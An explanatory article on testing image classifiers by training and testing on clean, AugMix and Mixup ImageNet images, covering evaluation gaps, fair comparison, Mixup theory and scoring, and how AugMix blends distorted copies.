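# Testing the robustness of image classifiers by training and testing on ImageNet, AugMix and Mixup images

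## The three kinds of image and the nine combinations of training and testing

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and assigns a probability to each of a fixed list of classes, such as "tabby cat" or "school bus". Most classifiers today are neural networks. Engineers train them on a large set of labelled photographs, adjusting the network's weights after every batch to make the labelled class more probable. They go through the whole set many times, and each pass is called an epoch.

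For well over a decade, the usual set of photographs has been the part of ImageNet used in an annual competition that began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers queried image search engines in several languages for each of 1,000 classes, then paid workers on an online marketplace to vote on whether each picture showed an example of the class. The version in use since 2012 has 1,281,167 training images, between 732 and 1,300 per class, and 50,000 validation images, exactly 50 per class. Every image has a single label, even if it shows several objects, and some of the distinctions between classes are fine, such as those among the 120 breeds of dog. The organisers also collected 100,000 test images but did not release the labels, so researchers mostly report accuracy on the validation images.

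The usual score is top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which the most probable class is the labelled one. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the labelled class is among the five most probable. Papers often report the error instead, which is 100% minus the accuracy. A ResNet-50, the 50-layer network used in most of the ImageNet experiments below, gets about 76% top-1 accuracy with ordinary training. *Affinity and Diversity* (Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues, 2020) reports 76.06%.

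That 76% was measured under favourable conditions. The organisers gathered the validation photographs with the same search strategy as the training photographs, so the two sets look alike. Photographs from outside the benchmark often look different. Any difference between the data used to train a classifier and the data it is later tested or used on is called distribution shift, and it can greatly increase the classifier's error. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Cubuk and colleagues, 2019) cites an earlier measurement in which the error of modern classifiers rose from 22% on the usual ImageNet images to 64% on copies with added noise, blur and similar damage.

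One common response is data augmentation, which means randomly altering the training images so that the network rarely gets exactly the same pixels twice. Random cropping and flipping are so routine that a photograph altered only by these and resizing still counts as clean. AugMix and Mixup alter the images more heavily.

AugMix, the method of Hendrycks and colleagues, distorts several copies of one photograph (by rotating or shifting them, for example), averages the copies with random weights and blends the result with the original. The label does not change. Mixup, which Zhang, Cisse and colleagues introduced in *mixup* (2017), averages two different photographs pixel by pixel with a random weight. It averages their labels with the same weight, so a blend may count as 70% dog and 30% car.

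### The grid and its two gaps

With three kinds of image to train on and three to test on, there are nine combinations. Write A(i, j) for the accuracy of a classifier trained on images of kind i and tested on images of kind j. The nine values make up the train-test grid:

| | Tested on clean | Tested on AugMix | Tested on Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean | A(clean, clean) | A(clean, AugMix) | A(clean, Mixup) |
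| Trained on AugMix | A(AugMix, clean) | A(AugMix, AugMix) | A(AugMix, Mixup) |
| Trained on Mixup | A(Mixup, clean) | A(Mixup, AugMix) | A(Mixup, Mixup) |

The matched cases lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. Each row shows one classifier tested on different kinds of image, and each column shows different classifiers tested on the same kind. Comparing results along a row and down a column gives two different measures of how much a mismatch reduces performance, which are easy to confuse.

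The same-model gap, A(i, i) − A(i, j), is the number of points a classifier trained on images of kind i loses when it is tested on kind j instead of kind i. The same-test gap, A(j, j) − A(i, j), compares two classifiers on the same test images of kind j, one trained on kind j and the other on kind i.

Adding and subtracting A(j, j) connects them:

A(i, i) − A(i, j) = [A(j, j) − A(i, j)] + [A(i, i) − A(j, j)]

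So the same-model gap equals the same-test gap plus a remainder, which is the difference in accuracy between two classifiers, each tested on the kind of image it was trained on. The remainder reflects how hard each kind of image is even for a classifier that has trained on it. If distortion has removed the detail that distinguishes two breeds of terrier, training on distorted images can't restore it, and the resulting loss of accuracy is part of the remainder.

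Suppose, using invented numbers, that a classifier trained on clean images gets 76% on clean images and 60% on AugMix images, while one trained on AugMix images gets 72% on AugMix images. The clean-trained classifier's same-model gap is 76 − 60 = 16 points. Unfamiliarity with AugMix images explains only 12 of these points, which is the same-test gap (72 − 60). The other 4 (76 − 72) arise because AugMix images are harder, even for a classifier trained on them.

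With the same invented numbers, the AugMix-trained classifier scores 5 points higher on clean photographs than on AugMix images, so its same-model gap is −5. That gap is the sum of a same-test gap of −1 (76 − 77) and a remainder of −4 (72 − 76). The classifier does better on images it did not train on mostly because clean photographs are easier to classify.

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) found something similar in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which removes local texture such as fur or metal but mostly keeps the shapes. They then measured top-5 accuracy for all four combinations of training and testing on ordinary and stylised images. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary images got 92.9% on ordinary images and 16.4% on stylised ones. A ResNet-50 trained on stylised images got 79.0%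 on stylised images and 82.6% on ordinary ones, a same-model gap of −3.6 points.

Geirhos and colleagues ran the same grid on three BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 that can use only small patches of the picture (33, 17 or 9 pixels across) and so cannot take in an overall shape. Splitting the gaps of the ordinarily trained networks gives this, in percentage points:

| Network | Same-model gap, ordinary to stylised | Same-test gap on stylised images | Remainder |
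|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.5 | 62.6 | 13.9 |
| BagNet-33 | 82.2 | 44.7 | 37.5 |
| BagNet-17 | 77.8 | 26.8 | 51.0 |
| BagNet-9 | 68.6 | 8.6 | 60.0 |

ResNet-50 and BagNet-17 have nearly the same same-model gap, but ResNet-50 benefits much more from training on stylised images. Switching to them raises its score on stylised images by 62.6 points, compared with 26.8 for BagNet-17. BagNet-9 gains hardly anything, because patches nine pixels wide contain little but texture, and stylising removes that texture.

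Someone who already has a classifier and wants to know how well it will handle altered images needs the same-model gap. Someone deciding whether to retrain on altered images needs the same-test gap, which requires training a second model. The same-model gap is more common, probably because it requires only one model. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues measure it for hundreds of augmentations, with the sign reversed, and call it Affinity. Affinity is a clean-trained model's accuracy on altered validation images minus its accuracy on clean ones. They note as an advantage that it requires training only on clean images. However, Affinity cannot show whether accuracy fell because the altered images are unfamiliar or because they are harder to classify.

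The remainder also depends on how good the classifier behind A(j, j) is. If the AugMix-trained network in the invented example had stopped training too early and reached only 68% on AugMix images, the same-test gap would shrink from 12 points to 8 and the remainder would grow from 4 to 8, although the images would be no harder. Mixup images have two labels, so scoring them requires a rule for what counts as a correct answer, and a stricter rule makes the same images harder to classify correctly.

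### Running the comparison fairly

The test images should be altered copies of validation photographs only. A blend of two training photographs is a poor test, since the network may have memorised both. During training, the program normally draws a new random alteration every time it loads a photograph. For testing, it should make each alteration once, from a fixed random seed (the number that determines a program's random choices), and store the results so that every classifier gets identical files. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues specify in their definition that the augmentation is applied once to each validation image. For Mixup, the stored record has to include which photographs the program paired and with what weights. All nine cells should also use the same crop. A second test set made from a different seed is an easy way to check whether the first draw was unusual.

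Keeping the training equal is harder, and differences in training can change the result. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with and without Mixup. After 90 epochs, the top-1 error on clean images was 23.3% with Mixup and 23.5% without. After 200 epochs, it was 22.1% with Mixup and 23.6% without. Longer training alone increased Mixup's advantage from 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points. Comparing Mixup after 200 epochs with the baseline after 90 would give an advantage of 1.4 points, although the difference was only 0.2 points when both were trained for 90 epochs.

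The same worry applies to AugMix. Hendrycks and colleagues report clean errors of 22.4% for AugMix and 23.9% for standard training, also with ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They trained with AugMix for 180 epochs but give no number for the standard classifier, citing only an established recipe. Some of the 1.5-point difference may therefore come from longer training. Even with equal epochs, AugMix would use more computation, because it runs the original photograph and two AugMix copies through the network at each step. It also adds a consistency loss, a penalty for giving different predictions to versions of the same photograph. The AugMix row of the grid therefore differs from the clean row in its training objective as well as its images, and a careful study would include a version without the extra loss.

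Methods tuned with equal effort can need different settings. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of 32-by-32-pixel photographs with 10 and 100 classes, Hendrycks and colleagues followed earlier work in using a weight decay (a penalty on large network weights) of 0.0001 for Mixup and 0.0005 for every other method. Using one value for all of them would have put at least one method at a disadvantage. It is better to try the same number of settings for each method and compare the results on training photographs set aside for this purpose. Choosing settings on the validation images and then reporting accuracy on those same images favors whichever method had the most tries.

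One source of chance variation in a score is the choice of test images. A different 50,000 images from the same source would give a slightly different score. For an accuracy p on n images, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 77% on 50,000 images, this is √(0.77 × 0.23 / 50,000) ≈ 0.0019, or about 0.19 percentage points, so roughly 95% of such samples would give a score within 0.37 points of the true value.

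Comparing two classifiers on the same images is more precise than this suggests, because they tend to fail on the same difficult photographs, and shared failures don't affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the AugMix-trained classifier alone is right on 5.5% of the images, the clean-trained classifier alone is right on 4.5%, and both are right or both are wrong on the rest. The difference in accuracy is 1 point, with a standard error of about 0.14 points. If each classifier were tested on a separate sample of 50,000 images, with accuracies of 77% and 76%, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.27 points.

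None of this covers the variation between training runs. Two runs of the same recipe produce different classifiers because they start from different random weights and process the photographs in a different order. The 0.19 points describe only how one trained classifier would perform on other photographs. Measuring the variation between runs requires training several times and reporting the spread, and a larger test set would not replace this.

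On CIFAR-10, Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues report 89.7% accuracy for clean training with a standard error of 0.1 points over ten runs, which implies a standard deviation of very roughly 0.3 points between single runs. The spread can be much larger. The supplement to *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (2026), which averages three runs per setting, reports standard deviations as high as 1.55 points on CIFAR-10, though that is the largest value in a big table. ImageNet runs take far more compute, so they are repeated less often, and the 76.06% that Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues report has no error bar. If ImageNet runs also had a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the difference between two three-run averages would have a standard error of about 0.24 points from this variation alone, which is enough to make a half-point advantage doubtful.

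### Two meanings of "cross-dataset"

Researchers sometimes call a grid like this a cross-dataset evaluation, though all the test sets here are altered versions of the same 50,000 photographs. The objects and photographers stay the same, and the labels change only when Mixup averages them. Any fall in accuracy therefore comes from the alteration, and for AugMix one can compare the results photograph by photograph to see where it happened.

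The other meaning involves separately collected images. These may differ from ImageNet in subject, viewpoint, source and labelling procedure all at once, so a fall in accuracy does not show which difference was responsible. *NoisyMix* (2022), a paper on a related augmentation method, distinguishes synthetic from natural distribution shifts. Its synthetic example is ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet validation images with artificial corruptions such as noise and blur. Its natural example is ImageNet-R, which contains renditions of ImageNet classes as graffiti, origami and cartoons. A classifier that does well on altered copies may still do poorly on a separate collection, and a paper that reports "cross-dataset robustness" may have tested only one of the two.

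### The published evidence comes in parts

Large train-test grids exist for other alterations. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) grouped part of ImageNet into 16 everyday classes. They trained nine networks on one type of image each (colour, greyscale, low contrast, various kinds of noise and filtering) and tested every network on every type. The networks beat human observers on the distortion they had trained on but did badly on most others. For example, a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, fell to chance level on uniform noise, although the two look much the same to a person. In *Data Augmentation in Training CNNs*, Akbiyik (2023) ran a similar experiment with 52 networks and several types and strengths of noise, on two small subsets of ImageNet.

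No published ImageNet study appears to report accuracy for all nine combinations of training and testing on clean, AugMix and Mixup images. Few report accuracy on the augmented images themselves, probably because people who propose an augmentation want to show that it improves accuracy on clean photographs or on types of image damage not seen in training.

The clean column is the best documented, but even its figures come from separate papers. Converted to accuracies, the ResNet-50 results of Hendrycks and colleagues are 76.1% for standard training and 77.6% for AugMix. Those of Zhang and colleagues at 200 epochs are 76.4% for standard training and 77.9% for Mixup. Mixup's accuracy is 0.3 points higher than AugMix's, but its baseline is also 0.3 points higher and the training schedules differ. The ImageNet tables in *AugMix* don't include Mixup, so they can't show which method gives higher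 clean accuracy.

Papers that train with both AugMix and Mixup tend to test on other kinds of image. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) includes both in its comparisons but tests robustness on corrupted versions of CIFAR and of Tiny ImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with small pictures. The evidence for the cells with AugMix or Mixup test images comes largely from CIFAR. *Untapped Potential of Data Augmentation* (2020) tests AugMix-trained CIFAR classifiers on the distortions used in their training, with and without the blending step. Zhang and colleagues tested a clean-trained and a Mixup-trained CIFAR-10 network on identical Mixup blends. This is very nearly a same-test comparison, but they blended training photographs and counted a prediction as a miss only when it matched neither photograph's label.

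## Mixup: blending two photographs and testing between them

To make a Mixup image, Zhang and colleagues pick two training examples at random, each a photograph x with a label y, and draw a mixing weight λ between 0 and 1. The same weight applies to the pixels and the labels:

x̃ = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂

ỹ = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

Averaging labels requires each label to be a list of numbers, one per class, with a 1 for the class in the photograph and a 0 for every other class. Suppose the first photograph shows a dog, the second shows a car, and λ = 0.7. A pixel with brightness 200 in the dog photograph and 60 in the car photograph gets brightness 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 60 = 158. The blended picture looks like a double exposure with a faint car in it. Its label is 0.7 for dog, 0.3 for car and 0 for everything else. A label that divides its weight among classes is called a soft label.

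The network trains on the blend with cross-entropy, a loss that is low when the network gives high probability to the labelled class or classes. Here the loss is −0.7 ln p(dog) − 0.3 ln p(car), where p is the network's probability for each class, and it is lowest when p(dog) is 0.7 and p(car) is 0.3. *Harnessing Hard Mixed Samples with Decoupled Regularizer* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) derives the gradient of this loss with respect to the network's raw scores, which shows how the loss changes as each score rises. Training moves each score against its gradient to reduce the loss. The gradient for the dog score is p(dog) − 0.7. If the network gives the dog 95%, the gradient is positive and training lowers the dog score, even though the dog is in the picture.

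The published code draws one λ per batch and blends the batch with a shuffled copy of itself. This is convenient for training, but for a test set it is better to draw λ separately for every pair. Otherwise, with batches of 1,000, a test set of 50,000 blends would contain only 50 different weights.

### How α controls the blends

The weight λ comes from a Beta(α, α) distribution, whose density is proportional to λ^(α−1)(1 − λ)^(α−1). With α = 1, every weight is equally likely. With α below 1, weights near 0 and 1 are most likely, so one photograph usually dominates. With α above 1, weights near one half are most likely. El-Laham, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025) note in *Mixup Regularization* that Mixup becomes ordinary training as α approaches 0, and that every blend becomes half and half as α grows without bound.

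It is easy to calculate how often the fainter photograph has more than 10% of the weight. For α = 1, this is the length of the interval from 0.1 to 0.9, or 80%. For α = 0.2, the density is λ^(−0.8)(1 − λ)^(−0.8) divided by 9.50. Integrating from 0 to 0.1 gives 3.20/9.50 ≈ 0.337, and the interval from 0.9 to 1 has the same area by symmetry. That leaves about 0.327, or one blend in three. The same calculation for other values gives:

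| α | Average weight of the fainter photograph | Blends where it has over 10% | Blends where it has under 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.4 | 16% | 52% | 19% |
| 1 | 25% | 80% | 2% |
| 8 | 40% | over 99.9% | practically none |

Zhang and colleagues used α = 0.2 for ResNet-50 on ImageNet and α = 1 on CIFAR-10. At α = 0.2, about two blends in five give one photograph a weight under 1%, which changes each pixel by at most two or three brightness levels out of 255, so these blends are practically clean photographs. A clean-trained classifier would probably lose much less accuracy on a Mixup test set made with α = 0.2 than on one made with α = 1. Each result in the Mixup column of the train-test grid therefore needs to be reported with its α.

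Blending also reduces contrast. If two unrelated photographs have the same standard deviation of pixel values, their blend at λ = 0.7 has √(0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.76 times that standard deviation. Part of a classifier's difficulty with blends may therefore come from the lower contrast rather than the second object.

### The reasoning behind training on blends

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the n training examples:

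R(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the classifier and ℓ is the loss. Minimising this average is called empirical risk minimisation. The average stands in for the loss on photographs in general, which is what people care about. A large network can bring the average close to zero by memorising the training examples, which leaves its behaviour on other inputs undetermined.

Vicinal risk minimisation replaces each example with a neighbourhood of artificial ones and minimises the average loss over them. Zhang, Hsieh and Tao (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Vicinal Risk Minimization Principle*, trace the idea to the statistician Vladimir Vapnik and describe two equivalent interpretations. In the first, the neighbourhoods approximate the true distribution of photographs better than isolated points do. The second keeps the original points but averages each one's loss over its neighbourhood.

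Cropping and flipping fit this description easily, since the neighbours of a dog photograph are slightly different dog photographs. Mixup fits it less obviously, because it counts any point on the straight line between a photograph and any other training photograph as a neighbour. The neighbours of a dog photograph can therefore include an equal blend of a dog and a car.

The label changes at a constant rate along such a line. A network that fits the labels must shift its probability steadily from dog to car as λ falls, so Mixup favours linear behaviour between examples. Zhang and colleagues argue that this linearity reduces erratic swings in predictions away from the training data, and that it is one of the simplest ways a function can behave between two points.

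Mixup assumes that a good classifier's predictions change linearly between two images, but for many blends this assumption is wrong. *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compares the Mixup label with the blend's true class. Unless the true class probabilities also change linearly between the two images, some blends get the wrong label. For example, the label is wrong if a blend of two animals looks like a third. Mixup can still help if the extra examples improve the classifier more than the wrong labels harm it, but only experiments can show whether they do.

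Most of Mixup's benefit comes from averaging the labels. Zhang and colleagues trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 in several ways, trying two weight decays for each. The best test error was 5.18% with ordinary training and 4.24% with Mixup. When they blended the photographs but gave each blend only the label of the more heavily weighted one, the error was 5.17%, practically no improvement over ordinary training. Blending pairs from the same class, which also leaves a single label, gave 5.23%. Without label averaging, Mixup changes only the photograph, as rotation, blur and the distortions in AugMix do.

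Mixup's labels don't have to be soft. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization* that the average Mixup loss stays the same if each blend has one ordinary label and the weight of the labelled photograph comes from Beta(α + 1, α). This is equivalent to choosing each label at random according to the weights, so that the 70–30 picture is labelled "dog" 70% of the time and "car" 30% of the time. The failed variant always labelled it "dog", so it seems to matter that the fainter photograph sometimes supplies the label, in proportion to its weight. With α = 1, this happens in a quarter of all cases.

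### Scoring a picture that has two answers

A Mixup test image blends two photographs, so it has no single correct label, and researchers have scored classifiers on such images in several ways. Distorted photographs need no new scoring rule because a photograph of a dog keeps the label "dog" after it is distorted.

The most lenient rule counts an error only if the top prediction is neither of the two source classes, which Zhang and colleagues call a "miss". *AutoMix* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports the complement, the share of blends for which the top prediction is one of the two. It also reports a stricter score, top-2 accuracy, which requires the two most probable classes to be the two source classes, in either order. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (2022) calls this top-pair accuracy. Blends can also be scored by ordinary accuracy, with the class of the photograph with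 the larger weight as the right answer, or by cross-entropy against the soft label.

These scores can disagree about the same prediction. Take the blend of 70% dog and 30% car again, with four invented predictions:

| Prediction | Miss? | Heavier class right? | Top-2 right? | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog 70%, car 30% | no | yes | yes | 0.61 |
| dog 97%, wolf 2%, car 1% | no | yes | no | 1.40 |
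| car 60%, dog 40% | no | no | yes | 0.79 |
| wolf 40%, dog 35%, car 25% | yes | no | no | 1.15 |

The confident "dog" prediction has the highest cross-entropy, higher than that of a prediction whose top choice is an animal in neither photograph. A classifier trained on clean images learns to put nearly all its probability on one class, so it can have a very high loss on blends while naming one of the objects nearly every time.

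Each score also has a weakness. Accepting either class as correct never penalizes a classifier that correctly identifies only one of the two photographs. Top-2 accuracy requires both classes, which is unreasonable when the fainter photograph has under 1% of the weight, as it does in 42% of blends at α = 0.2. Accuracy on the heavier class is least meaningful when the weights are nearly equal. With α = 1, one blend in ten has a weight between 0.45 and 0.55, and the choice of "right" answer there is close to arbitrary. For the grid, heavier-class accuracy seems the best choice, because it becomes ordinary top-1 accuracy as λ approaches 1 and so can be compared with the clean column. Breaking the results down by λ would show how much of the error comes from the near-ties. Pairs from the same class, about one in ten on CIFAR-10 but only one in a thousand on ImageNet, are best left out or scored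 separately.

Cross-entropy has one more peculiarity, which is that even a perfect classifier cannot bring it to zero. If the classifier outputs the soft label exactly, the loss that remains is the entropy of the label, −λ ln λ − (1 − λ) ln(1 − λ). For λ = 0.7 this is 0.61, the value in the top row of the table. To find the lowest possible average for α = 1 and two different classes, integrate over all weights:

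∫₀¹ −λ ln λ dλ = [λ²/4 − (λ²/2) ln λ]₀¹ = 1/4

The term with 1 − λ gives another 1/4 by symmetry, so the floor is 0.5 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms). Liu, Wang and colleagues prove a version that includes pairs from the same class, whose labels have zero entropy. With C equally common classes, the floor becomes (C − 1)/(2C), which is 0.45 for CIFAR-10's ten classes and 0.4995 for ImageNet's thousand.

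The lowest possible loss on a Mixup test set is the average entropy of its labels, which is about 0.23 nats at α = 0.2 and approaches ln 2 ≈ 0.69 as α grows. A loss of 0.6 would therefore be close to perfect on one Mixup test set and poor on another, and comparing it directly with a loss on clean images would be meaningless. Subtracting the label entropy leaves the part of the loss that a better classifier could remove. In practice no classifier reaches the minimum, because it would have to recognise both objects and work out the exact mixing weight from the pixels.

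### The test between CIFAR-10 training images

Zhang and colleagues took two CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in whether they were trained with Mixup or on clean images, and tested both on the same blends of training images. The Mixup-trained network had fewer misses. It also had smaller gradients with respect to the input, so small changes to the pixels altered its output less.

The comparison has three limitations. Both networks had seen all the source photographs in training, so the test does not measure how they handle blends of new ones. Zhang and colleagues plot the results as curves but give no miss rates in the text. The miss rule also cannot detect the linear behaviour that is supposed to explain Mixup's success. A network that predicts "dog" with full confidence down to λ = 0.5 and then jumps to "car" has no misses, even though its output does not change linearly with λ.

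A more direct test would record the network's output at many weights along each line. In *Position*, a paper about how machine-learning researchers should test ideas, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) uses Mixup as an example and suggests plotting the raw scores (logits) against λ, expecting a roughly straight line. However, if the probabilities follow λ exactly, the difference between the dog and car logits is ln(λ/(1 − λ)), which is nearly straight in the middle but steepens sharply towards both ends. It is 0.85 at λ = 0.7, 2.2 at 0.9 and 4.6 at 0.99. Plotting the probabilities would be a cleaner test, because Mixup trains them to follow λ.

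The smaller gradients give a little protection. Zhang and colleagues attacked ImageNet classifiers by changing the pixels slightly in whatever direction most increased the loss. With a single step, the top-1 error of a ResNet-101 was 90.7% after ordinary training and 75.2% after Mixup. With ten smaller steps, the errors were 99.9% and 99.6%.

### Clean ImageNet accuracy and the cost of strong mixing

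As the ResNet-50 results in the previous section showed, Mixup's advantage on clean ImageNet photographs grows with longer training. The table below adds two larger networks that Zhang and colleagues trained. It gives top-1 errors in per cent, with α = 0.2 for the two ResNets and α = 0.4 for ResNeXt-101, a related network (here in its smaller version):

| Network | Epochs | Standard training | Mixup | Improvement |
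|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 90 | 23.5 | 23.3 | 0.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 200 | 23.6 | 22.1 | 1.5 |
| ResNet-101 | 90 | 22.1 | 21.5 | 0.6 |
| ResNet-101 | 200 | 22.0 | 20.8 | 1.2 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 90 | 21.2 | 20.7 | 0.5 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 200 | 21.3 | 20.1 | 1.2 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger networks and longer training both increase the benefit of Mixup. Their table supports the claim about training length much better than the claim about network size. At 90 epochs the larger networks gain more, but at 200 epochs ResNet-50 gains the most. The 90-epoch comparison is also weaker for the two ResNets, because their standard-training figures come from an earlier paper by another team. The results have no error bars, and an improvement of 0.2 points could easily be chance. At 200 epochs all three networks improve by more than a point, which is less likely to be chance.

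Liu, Li and colleagues argue that Mixup starts slowly and needs more epochs because the two labels in a blend compete. The network's probabilities have to add up to one, so raising the dog's probability tends to lower the car's.

Training with Mixup for longer does not improve accuracy indefinitely. When Liu, Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for up to 1,600 epochs without cropping or flipping, the Mixup network's test accuracy began to fall after about 200 epochs. The ordinarily trained network's accuracy did not fall in this way. With cropping and flipping, on a tenth of the data, the decline came much later. They attribute the decline to the wrong labels described above. They suggest that the network first learns what most blends have in common and only later starts fitting the wrong labels. Their mathematical support for this comes from a simple regression model, not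 a deep classifier, and they ran no ImageNet experiments. Their results don't cast doubt on the 200-epoch figures in the table, but they are a reason not to assume that training for 2,000 epochs would improve them.

On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues found that Mixup improved results for α between 0.1 and 0.4, while large values led to underfitting, which means that the network fails to fit even its training data. As α grew very large, the error on the real training photographs rose significantly. On CIFAR-10, that error stayed very low even when the network trained only on half-and-half blends. Large values can even help on CIFAR-10 when many labels are wrong. With half the training labels replaced at random, the final test error was 44.6% with ordinary training and 12.7% with Mixup at α = 32.

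A small example in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) shows how fitting blends can worsen the fit to real data. The input x is either −1 or 1, and the correct label is "positive" a quarter of the time at −1 and three quarters of the time at 1. A logistic model, an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, can match both frequencies exactly. The blend at x = 0.5 is three parts of the point at 1 to one part of the point at −1. Its average Mixup label is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% positive, but the curve that matches the real data gives 63.4%. The average labels lie on a straight line between the two points, and the curve departs from that line at every blend except the midpoint. Training with Mixup at α = 1 therefore produces a flatter curve, which no longer reaches 75% at x = 1.

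A more flexible model could fit both the blends and the real points. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) finds that, for such models and under mild conditions, minimising the Mixup loss also minimises the ordinary one, although it constructs a case where this fails. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' conjecture that networks with more capacity would tolerate larger values of α. A ResNet-50 has plenty of capacity for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, but ImageNet's thousand classes and 1.28 million photographs, each blended with all the others, are much harder to fit.

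### Recent theory on why Mixup helps

Earlier theory, such as *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?* (2020), rewrites the Mixup loss as approximately the ordinary loss plus penalties that constrain the network. Li and colleagues instead study which features a network learns, using a three-layer network and idealised images in which each class has two distinguishing features, such as the nose and tail of an aircraft, scattered among patches of noise. Blending makes these features fainter and adds features from another class, so the network has to respond more strongly to the true features to reach a low loss.

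Their theorem shows that if blending weakens the true features by C₂ and strengthens the misleading ones by C₃, the network responds to the true features at least 0.6/(0.6 − C₂ − C₃) times as strongly as after ordinary training. For example, with C₂ = 0.2 and C₃ = 0.1, the response at least doubles. The stronger response helps on images with extra noise. On test images like the training images, the theorem predicts the same accuracy with and without Mixup.

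That last prediction fits badly with what happens in practice, including in Li and colleagues' own experiments. When they tested two networks on clean images from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, adding Mixup to random cropping raised accuracy by 1.8 to 2.7 points in all four cases. They take these gains as support for their theory. They could be right if real test photographs contain more unfamiliar clutter than the idealised ones do, but the theorem does not show this. The theorem also assumes that the labelled photograph is always the stronger part of the blend, whereas by their own result about single labels, it is the weaker part a quarter of the time when α = 1.

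## AugMix: blending a photograph with distorted copies of itself

Unlike Mixup, AugMix needs no soft labels, because it blends a photograph only with distorted copies of itself.

Hendrycks and colleagues make an AugMix image from a photograph x as follows:

1. Draw three operations at random from a fixed list that includes rotating and shifting the picture. Apply only the first, the first two or all three, with equal probability. This sequence is a chain, and its result is one distorted copy.
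2. Make two more copies with new chains, starting from x each time.
3. Draw three random weights that add up to 1, and average the copies with them.
4. Draw another random weight m between 0 and 1, and blend the average with the original.

With c₁, c₂ and c₃ for the copies and w₁, w₂ and w₃ for their weights, the AugMix image is

x̃ = m x + (1 − m)(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃)

Suppose the copies get weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the original gets m = 0.4. The copies share the remaining 0.6, so their final weights are 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. If a pixel has brightness 200 in the original and 160, 60 and 250 in the copies, its brightness in the blend is 0.40 × 200 + 0.30 × 160 + 0.18 × 60 + 0.12 × 250 ≈ 169.

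The copies' weights come from a Dirichlet(1, 1, 1) distribution, which makes every division of 1 into three parts equally likely. The weight m comes from Beta(1, 1), the uniform distribution that Mixup uses with α = 1. On average, the original therefore gets half the weight and each copy gets a sixth.

Heavily distorted results are fairly uncommon. For one copy to make up over half of the picture, (1 − m)w has to exceed 1/2. A copy's weight w exceeds t with probability (1 − t)², so averaging over u = 1 − m gives

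∫ from ½ to 1 of (1 − 1/(2u))² du = 3/4 − ln 2 ≈ 0.057

The original photograph makes up more than half of the blended picture in 50% of cases, and one of the three distorted copies does in about 17%. In the other 33%, no single version makes up more than half.

Blending lets Hendrycks and colleagues use varied distortions without ruining the picture. If an operation can repeat within a chain, nine operations give 9 + 81 + 729 = 819 possible chains of one to three operations, and about 550 million ordered sets of three chains, even before the strength of each distortion varies. Longer chains would also add variety, but the result soon stops looking like a photograph.

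### The operations and the overlap with ImageNet-C

The nine operations are rotation, horizontal and vertical shifts, horizontal and vertical shearing (slanting the picture), and four changes to the pixel values. Posterising reduces the number of brightness levels, solarising inverts the bright pixels, equalising spreads the brightness values evenly over the available range, and autocontrast stretches the values to fill that range. If an operation's strength can vary, the program chooses it at random.

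Hendrycks and colleagues took their operations from AutoAugment, an earlier method that searches for good combinations of distortions. They left out contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout (which blanks out a square), because these may overlap with ImageNet-C, the set of corrupted photographs they planned to test on. They also used no noise or blur. Otherwise, a good score could mean only that the network had been trained on the test corruptions.

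Software defaults can undo this precaution. The version of AugMix in torchvision, a library of image tools, includes brightness, contrast, colour and sharpness changes unless the user turns them off. A classifier trained with the default settings and tested on ImageNet-C is therefore tested partly on corruptions similar to those used in training.

The assumption that distortion preserves the label can also fail. Hendrycks and colleagues show that changing a bird's colours can make it look like a different species. ImageNet has many fine-grained animal classes, so this limits which operations are safe to use.

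### The consistency loss

For the original photograph and the two AugMix versions that accompany it at each training step, the network gives three lists of class probabilities, p₀, p₁ and p₂. The loss is

L = −ln p₀(y) + γ JS(p₀; p₁; p₂)

where y is the labelled class and γ is a fixed weight. The first term is the usual cross-entropy on the original photograph. The second is the consistency loss, which uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how much several probability distributions disagree. To calculate it, take the average prediction M = (p₀ + p₁ + p₂)/3 and then average the distances from it:

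JS(p₀; p₁; p₂) = ⅓ [KL(p₀‖M) + KL(p₁‖M) + KL(p₂‖M)]

KL(p‖M) = Σ p(c) ln(p(c)/M(c)), summed over the classes c

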